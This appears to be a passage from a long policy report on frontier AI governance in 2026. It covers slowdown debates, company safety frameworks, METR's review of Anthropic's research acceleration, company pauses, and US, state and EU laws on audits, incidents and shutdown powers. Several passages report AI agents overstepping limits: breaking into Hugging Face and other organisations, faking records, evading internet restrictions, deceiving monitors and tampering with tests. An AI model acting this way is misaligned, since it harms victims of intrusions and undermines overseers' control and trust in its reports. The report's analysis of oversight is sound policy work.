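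Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Infeasibility and undesirability are separate objections, and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from Kokotajlo's group, describes a limited version of such a deal. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the scenario, the United States and China strike a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

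Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused to do so on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Its suspicion is understandable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety, but he also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

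### Preparing for harm

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the ability to limit harms and recover from them when prevention fails. Their recommendations in "AI as Normal Technology" include early-warning systems and encouraging software developers to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The main advantage of such defences is that they don't require anyone to predict who will build a dangerous model or to persuade every country not to build one.

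They also argue that restricting who may build AI can increase the danger. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%, compared with 2% for two developers, which is a good reason to allow only a few. But if the likelier disaster is a flaw in a model that every bank and hospital relies on, a world with two developers is more fragile than one with ten. Whether a licensing rule is wise or harmful could therefore depend on which view of AI's future is right.

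*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, replies that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that calculations about what it cannot do will then be worthless. It argues that defences against today's attacks might fail against methods no person had thought of, and that resilience cannot help if a disaster kills everyone.

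The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for each side. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, so a victim's defences were useful even when the developer's monitoring failed. But the agents had already taken private data, and a more capable swarm might have done serious damage before anyone noticed.

### Making companies produce the evidence

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that governments should base AI policy on evidence and also use policy to produce more of it. They propose that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and track harms after release. These measures are far easier to reverse than a ban, and the evidence they produce would be useful whatever one expects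 of AI's future.

Amodei used to hold a similar view. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January he still thought transparency legislation was the right place to start. By November, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that research was accelerating, he wanted speed limits. A policy of gathering evidence should change in this way as evidence comes in, but he changed his mind much faster than most legislatures pass laws.

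The main danger is that the demand for evidence never ends. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that refuses to act without proof rewards the companies that reveal the least.

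Casper and colleagues favor gathering evidence and set out 15 goals for laws that would produce it. Bommasani's group would support much of their list. The two groups differ more over how strong the evidence should be before governments restrict anything. Companies can try to delay restrictions by asking for more studies. A government could limit this by deciding in advance which findings will trigger which restrictions. For example, it could require a company to stop using a model for AI research if independent testers catch the model tampering with their tests.

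### Building in competition and in the open

Trump, Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun all resist restrictions on AI development, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. Trump sees AI as a contest between countries. Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that anyone who wants AI to be safe should develop it openly instead of building it in secret and asking others to trust the result. LeCun worries mainly about concentrated power. He expects people to get most of what they read and learn through AI assistants, and warned in 2023 that campaigns about AI's dangers would leave a few companies in control of those assistants.

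LeCun's argument deserves the most weight, because safety rules could cause the outcome he fears. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a university or start-up cannot. If a model's parameters are public, outside researchers can examine it, people can adapt it to their own language, and no company can take it away from them. Competition also tends to bring the benefits sooner and at a lower price.

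But publishing a model also gives it to every rival country, which works against Trump's goal of winning the contest. The company also can't take the model back, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. If the model turns out to be dangerous, people who have downloaded it can keep it and train away its safeguards. LeCun's case is therefore much stronger for models whose dangers people already understand than for frontier models that developers have just finished.

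Competition also helps little if the winner cannot control what it has built. Each country may do better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and concluded that people must coordinate to slow the race down.

### What both camps signed

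The writers of *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" looked for policies they could support whichever of them turned out to be right. They published a list in Asterisk in November 2025, in the essay that also set out their shared forecasts. Most of the measures would be useful in both futures, though often for different reasons:

| Measure | If AI soon automates its own research | If AI changes the world gradually |
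|---|---|---|
| Developers must disclose their safety measures | The public hears of an acceleration while it can still respond | Regulators learn which precautions work |
| Independent auditors examine systems during and after training | They may catch a misaligned model before it helps build the next | They may catch faults before customers do |
| Whistleblowers and outside researchers get stronger legal protection | Staff can reveal a secret intelligence explosion | Staff can reveal ordinary negligence |
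| Governments hire more technical experts | Officials can tell when to intervene | Officials can write better rules for each industry |
| Defenders adopt AI | Networks are harder to attack before stronger systems arrive | Firms and hospitals are better protected against ordinary crime |

Both camps also want ways to control AI systems even if alignment fails. They agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

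Nothing on the list limits how fast AI may develop. The measures that remain despite the disagreement are mostly cheap ones that produce information, as the threshold example would predict. They could still achieve too little. Even METR had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public report. Mowshowitz writes that companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees have not fully provided it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who work in Kokotajlo's own group, warned in November that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerous work with official backing.

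Also, only two of the camps agreed to the statement. Nobody from MIRI signed it, and neither did anyone who wants governments to leave AI companies alone.

The experts have since come to agree on more. Kapoor and Narayanan now want companies to be liable for harm their agents do, and so does Amodei when a company has been careless. The experts could also come to agree on the tools that the July signatories asked for. Working out how to verify a slowdown costs far less than slowing down, so even someone who doubts that the world will ever need to slow AI development might fund that work to keep the option open. LeCun could object that a government might use such tools to protect the companies already in the lead.

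## What AI companies have taken on

While governments decide what to require, AI companies have mostly written their own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document describing what the company will do if its models become dangerous in a particular way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a beginner make a pathogen. It sets a threshold, chooses tests that should show when a model has crossed it, and promises a response, such as withholding the model until stronger safeguards are ready.

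People can accept a rule like this without agreeing about the future. Someone who doubts that AI will soon automate research gives up little by accepting a promise that takes effect only if it does. But the rule works only if someone can measure whether AI has crossed the threshold, and if the company keeps its promise even when that is expensive.

### One threshold in detail

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for automated research and development. Zinner explains that a single model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November, does not seem close to this. Even without such a model, the company would meet the threshold if AI helped it make two years of progress in one year.

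For that second test, the policy compares the current pace of progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The second comparison can be stricter. Anthropic's benchmark index now rises about 29 points a year. If it had once risen 18 points a year for a sustained period, the acceleration would be 1.6-fold rather than 1.9-fold.

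Most of the planned responses concern security and monitoring. Anthropic wants to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". It plans alignment assessments that use interpretability. It also wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

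None of these steps would slow the research. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### A warning at 1.97

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August that covered its models up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models. A test that every new model passes cannot show how much better the newest one is, so the assessment depends more on estimates of the overall pace of progress.

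In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, while the danger is still small.

METR is willing to criticize what Anthropic sends it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, METR found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

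METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's wording, "less than two". Anthropic had considered its private estimate more likely to be too high than too low.

Nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the uncertainty around METR's October estimate of 1.9 follows a bell curve on a ratio scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A company that acts only when it has probably crossed the threshold would not act on this estimate. With the same spread, a company that acts at a 10% chance of having crossed it would have acted when the central estimate reached about 1.55. Anthropic's policy also counts an expected doubling, which gives the company a good deal of room to choose between these readings.

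METR also published its review late, 16 weeks after the date the risk report covered. At twice the old pace, a company makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 32 weeks.

On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it told them that it had. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore learned of the decision from a prospectus, where false statements can lead to large damages in court.

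The company also told them that it was still "evaluating the implications", even though the threshold was meant to settle the implications in advance. The policy contained plans, but it did not say how the company should change its research once it had met the threshold.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Since May 2025 Anthropic has released models with classifiers, programs meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the 11-month lapse in the August report. The disclosure is a point in favour of risk reports, but it also means that the company wrongly believed for most of a year that a promised safeguard was working.

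### Promises dropped and added

Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor and the publication Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for this change is that a pause by a careful company may only let a careless one take the lead. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals. In his November essay, Dario Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause would rarely apply.

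Amodei still writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out if it was wrong.

OpenAI has proposed that developers should have a safety case before further frontier training. Like the stronger precautionary principle, this would put the burden of proof on the developer. Under an ordinary framework, a company may continue until a test shows danger. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. If a test misses half of all hidden aims, a company with a clean result may continue under an ordinary framework, but that result falls well short of a safety case.

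The proposal's strictness would depend on who judges the safety case. A company that approves its own arguments could carry on much as before, while a demanding outside judge might stop frontier training altogether.

### When companies have stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI gives the dates of its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Reuters and the Associated Press reported its later decisions:

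| When | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI's other training, testing and use of tools with its most capable models | OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards |
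| Late September | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic moved the start to January |

Most of these stops came after something went wrong. OpenAI acted in August because of the attack on Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites over the summer. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

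OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its limits. This is the best example of a company holding a model back before the public could use it. Outsiders had no way to force that decision, and if OpenAI later decides to release the model, they cannot check whether the problem is gone.

A company can still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began the rollout. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. That may well be a sensible response, but "Critical" in this framework does not mean that the company will keep the model to itself.

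Anthropic's November delay is unusual because no accident prompted it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, an Argentine news report, quotes Amodei as saying the company was acting proactively to strengthen security and alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and alignment work, and says it fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Freedom Bunker, a website that mocked the plan, reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse, and that it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

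The delay came while Anthropic was selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It had also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, or about $8 billion in an average six weeks. The delay doesn't waste all that money, since Anthropic can still use the chips to serve customers or study safety. But a company with bills this large has a strong reason to keep any delay short.

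Its rivals have not obviously waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

Outside shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to drop its delay or extend it, because Amodei and his six co-founders were to control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race.

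### Evaluators inside the building

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic announced its first such team on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. So evaluators are meant to see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

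Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level.

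METR's earlier work with AI companies shows how much such terms can vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

| Work by METR | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
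|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, early 2026 | It could keep some information private | METR noted few redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | It could veto the review or redact any part | It did neither, and METR made minor changes after comments |
| Assessment of research speed, November | It could redact anything not already public | It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative |
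| Work by the embedded team, from October | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

The new terms are better than the ones METR accepted for its assessment of research speed. They allow Anthropic to redact customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how models are built. If Anthropic redacts nothing else, METR should be able to publish evidence on research speed that it had to leave out in November. If METR still can't publish that evidence, the promise of employee-like access will have achieved much less than it appeared to.

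Mowshowitz thinks companies have held back some of the promised access partly to protect their intellectual property. The six people from METR may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with what they are allowed to read.

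### What the public cannot check

Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave a fuller defence, which ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off.

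The safety argument for secrecy is serious. If better research methods are driving an acceleration, a detailed account of them could help less careful companies accelerate too. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular deletion.

They also can't check METR's finding. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic's complaint that the published report "is missing too much". The missing evidence might show that the acceleration is more worrying than the public figures suggest, or that METR misread some ambiguous data.

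Anthropic could allow a check without publishing everything by giving the full report to a second group of evaluators, who would publish only whether and where they disagreed with METR. This would reveal little to competitors. Members of Congress could also read the report in private, and thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that they subpoena Anthropic.

A second opinion would be especially useful because METR works in a small field. One co-author of its assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's updated rules would require someone in that position to withdraw from the work. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR acknowledged in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, and its November conclusions were inconvenient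 for a company about to sell shares.

METR's greater weakness is that it still depends on company policy for the access it needs to do its work. Bank examiners don't need a bank's permission to inspect it.

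## What governments have required

The AI laws that American states have passed since 2025 mostly require developers to produce information by publishing safety plans, reporting incidents or hiring auditors. They create nothing quite like a bank examiner, who inspects banks on the government's behalf. Governments have done less to prepare for harm, for example by deciding who would pay for it. Few can order a frontier model off the market, though the European Union can.

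### Who the laws cover

The main laws define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's heavier duties start at 10²⁵. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, and 10,000 such chips would take about four months.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
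|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a summary of training data; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
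| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, under much the same thresholds | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | Registration, independence and a signed report | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

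The EU's rules have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Safety plans and incident reports

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. This makes promises that used to be voluntary legally binding, but the companies still write them and can weaken them, as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

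The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the agents' faked records would have qualified.

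Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks them to submit a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is hurt.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These employees may be the only people who can tell an official that a company isn't following its published framework.

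### Audits

In September California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their pay cannot depend on the result. This rule is looser than METR's practice of accepting no payment from developers.

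The second law takes effect a year later. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or carries out an audit of compliance with state law must then be registered. During the audit, an auditor may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company being audited. The METR researcher who declined an offer from Anthropic might not have broken that rule, though METR's own updated policy is stricter.

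Illinois provides the missing obligation. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028.

Auditors still need criteria to audit against. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington where Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. California's criteria could help with both problems, but developers may go through several generations of models before the state publishes them.

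### Preparing for harm

If someone sues a developer for harm, SB 813 treats an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The developer can use a good audit to argue that it took care, but the victim can still show otherwise.

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the developer was negligent. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. In the United States, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills aimed at that kind of case, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act. Both would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers.

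The Trump administration agrees about responsibility, at least in principle. "If your product does that, you are responsible," said Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, about AI that breaks into websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton heads the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Donald Trump created on 4 October. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".)

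The task force is studying threats to energy, transport, finance and the water supply. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter also covers whether the law should require AI companies to report hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027. Democrats in Congress have objected that the task force is no substitute for enforceable rules.

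### Orders to stop

The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw or recall it from the market. It can also test the model if documents don't provide enough information. These powers apply to access in Europe, so they could not directly stop a company from using the model for research in California.

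SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model, but the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could issue an "emergency order" suspending a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Covering internal use matters because a model could speed up AI research for months before the public sees it.

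Other bills would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain disasters. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research, which METR thinks Anthropic's models already have. Unless Congress makes that definition much more precise, the ban could cover systems that few people would call superintelligent.

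### Washington against the states

Congress has passed none of these bills, but parts of the federal government have tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes several attempts. A budget bill included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money.

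In February 2026 the White House also wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's Senate to oppose Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a presidential order nor a federal agency can cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued but before any judge had ruled on the law.

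Congress can override state laws. Two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, released an outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws that protect people better. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

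The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they usually need to end debate and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, expects a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### Promises and talks

For now, federal policy relies mainly on agreements. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House accord. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary and supports turning these steps into law only "over time".

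CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor may therefore start a month before the standards are agreed. Regular meetings between the companies are also legally risky, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

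Under a separate voluntary scheme dating from June, developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, according to TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State. The companies have not given the agencies a legal right to stop a release.

In late September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require companies to do anything.

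Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI, and the government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no bill to create one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

### One developer, two regimes

Suppose a Californian company with revenue of $5 billion finds that an unreleased model has doubled the pace of its research. It trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and only its own staff use it.

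SB 53 already requires the company's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. If the framework includes a response to a doubling in the pace of research, the company must carry it out. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. But faster research alone isn't a catastrophic risk under the law, so the summary could omit the doubling if the assessment didn't connect it with one. If the company discovers the doubling the day after filing a summary, the state might hear nothing for three months, in which time the company could make as much progress as it previously made in six.

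The EU's rules may not cover a model that is purely an internal tool, but they can apply from the start of training if the company intends to sell the model in Europe. The company would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training would pass 10²⁵ operations, well before it discovered any acceleration. It would also have to assess and reduce serious risks from developing the model. The AI Act's preamble mentions models "training other models" as a possible source of such risks.

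| What happens | What California must hear | What the EU must hear, if its rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Research doubles in pace | Nothing immediately, and perhaps a mention in the next summary of internal risk | An updated risk report, if the company has signed the code and the doubling undermines its earlier case that the risks were acceptable |
| The model deceives its monitors in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | An incident report within 15 days | An updated risk report, and an incident report if serious harm results |
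| The company releases the model | A public report that summarises its risk assessments | A report on the model's risks to the Commission's AI Office |

Neither regime requires the company to tell the public about the doubling when it happens. Investors might hear first, as Anthropic's did in November.

Chan and colleagues proposed ways to close this gap in their September paper. They want companies to report how far they have automated their research, and regulators to station inspectors inside those companies, according to a Korean news report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (정, 2026). Companies could easily report a single number each quarter, such as the 26% that Anthropic published in August, but its usefulness would depend on whether they all had to measure it the same way.

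### Can the rules work?

The thresholds will become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. In a little over two years, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only about 10²⁵, and the developer would not have to follow SB 53 for the new model. Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it, while California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. SB 53 also doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a company can replace one that has become too easy, but the company chooses the replacement.

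A federal law that froze state rules would make the problem of outdated rules worse. Fiefia said of one such proposal, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

Schruers and other critics also argue that compliance favours large firms, a concern LeCun shares. A duty that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies from its most demanding duties. The objection is stronger against the EU's threshold, which has no minimum revenue, and against a collection of state laws with differing definitions. New York reduced the second problem by adopting much of California's wording. Schruers's trade group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's assumption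 of faster AI adoption.

Governments may also lack the staff to judge what they receive. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not measure the acceleration precisely, and an official in an emergency office, who sees only a summary, is much less likely to manage it. Butler doubts that existing federal agencies have the necessary expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has specialists who test frontier models, but it relies on companies to give them access voluntarily.

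Hiring similar specialists would help, as would letting approved auditors do some of the work. Reports can be useful even before those specialists are hired, because investigators can compare them with a whistleblower's account or with what later goes wrong. But California keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, so outside researchers cannot check an individual company's report on the state's behalf.
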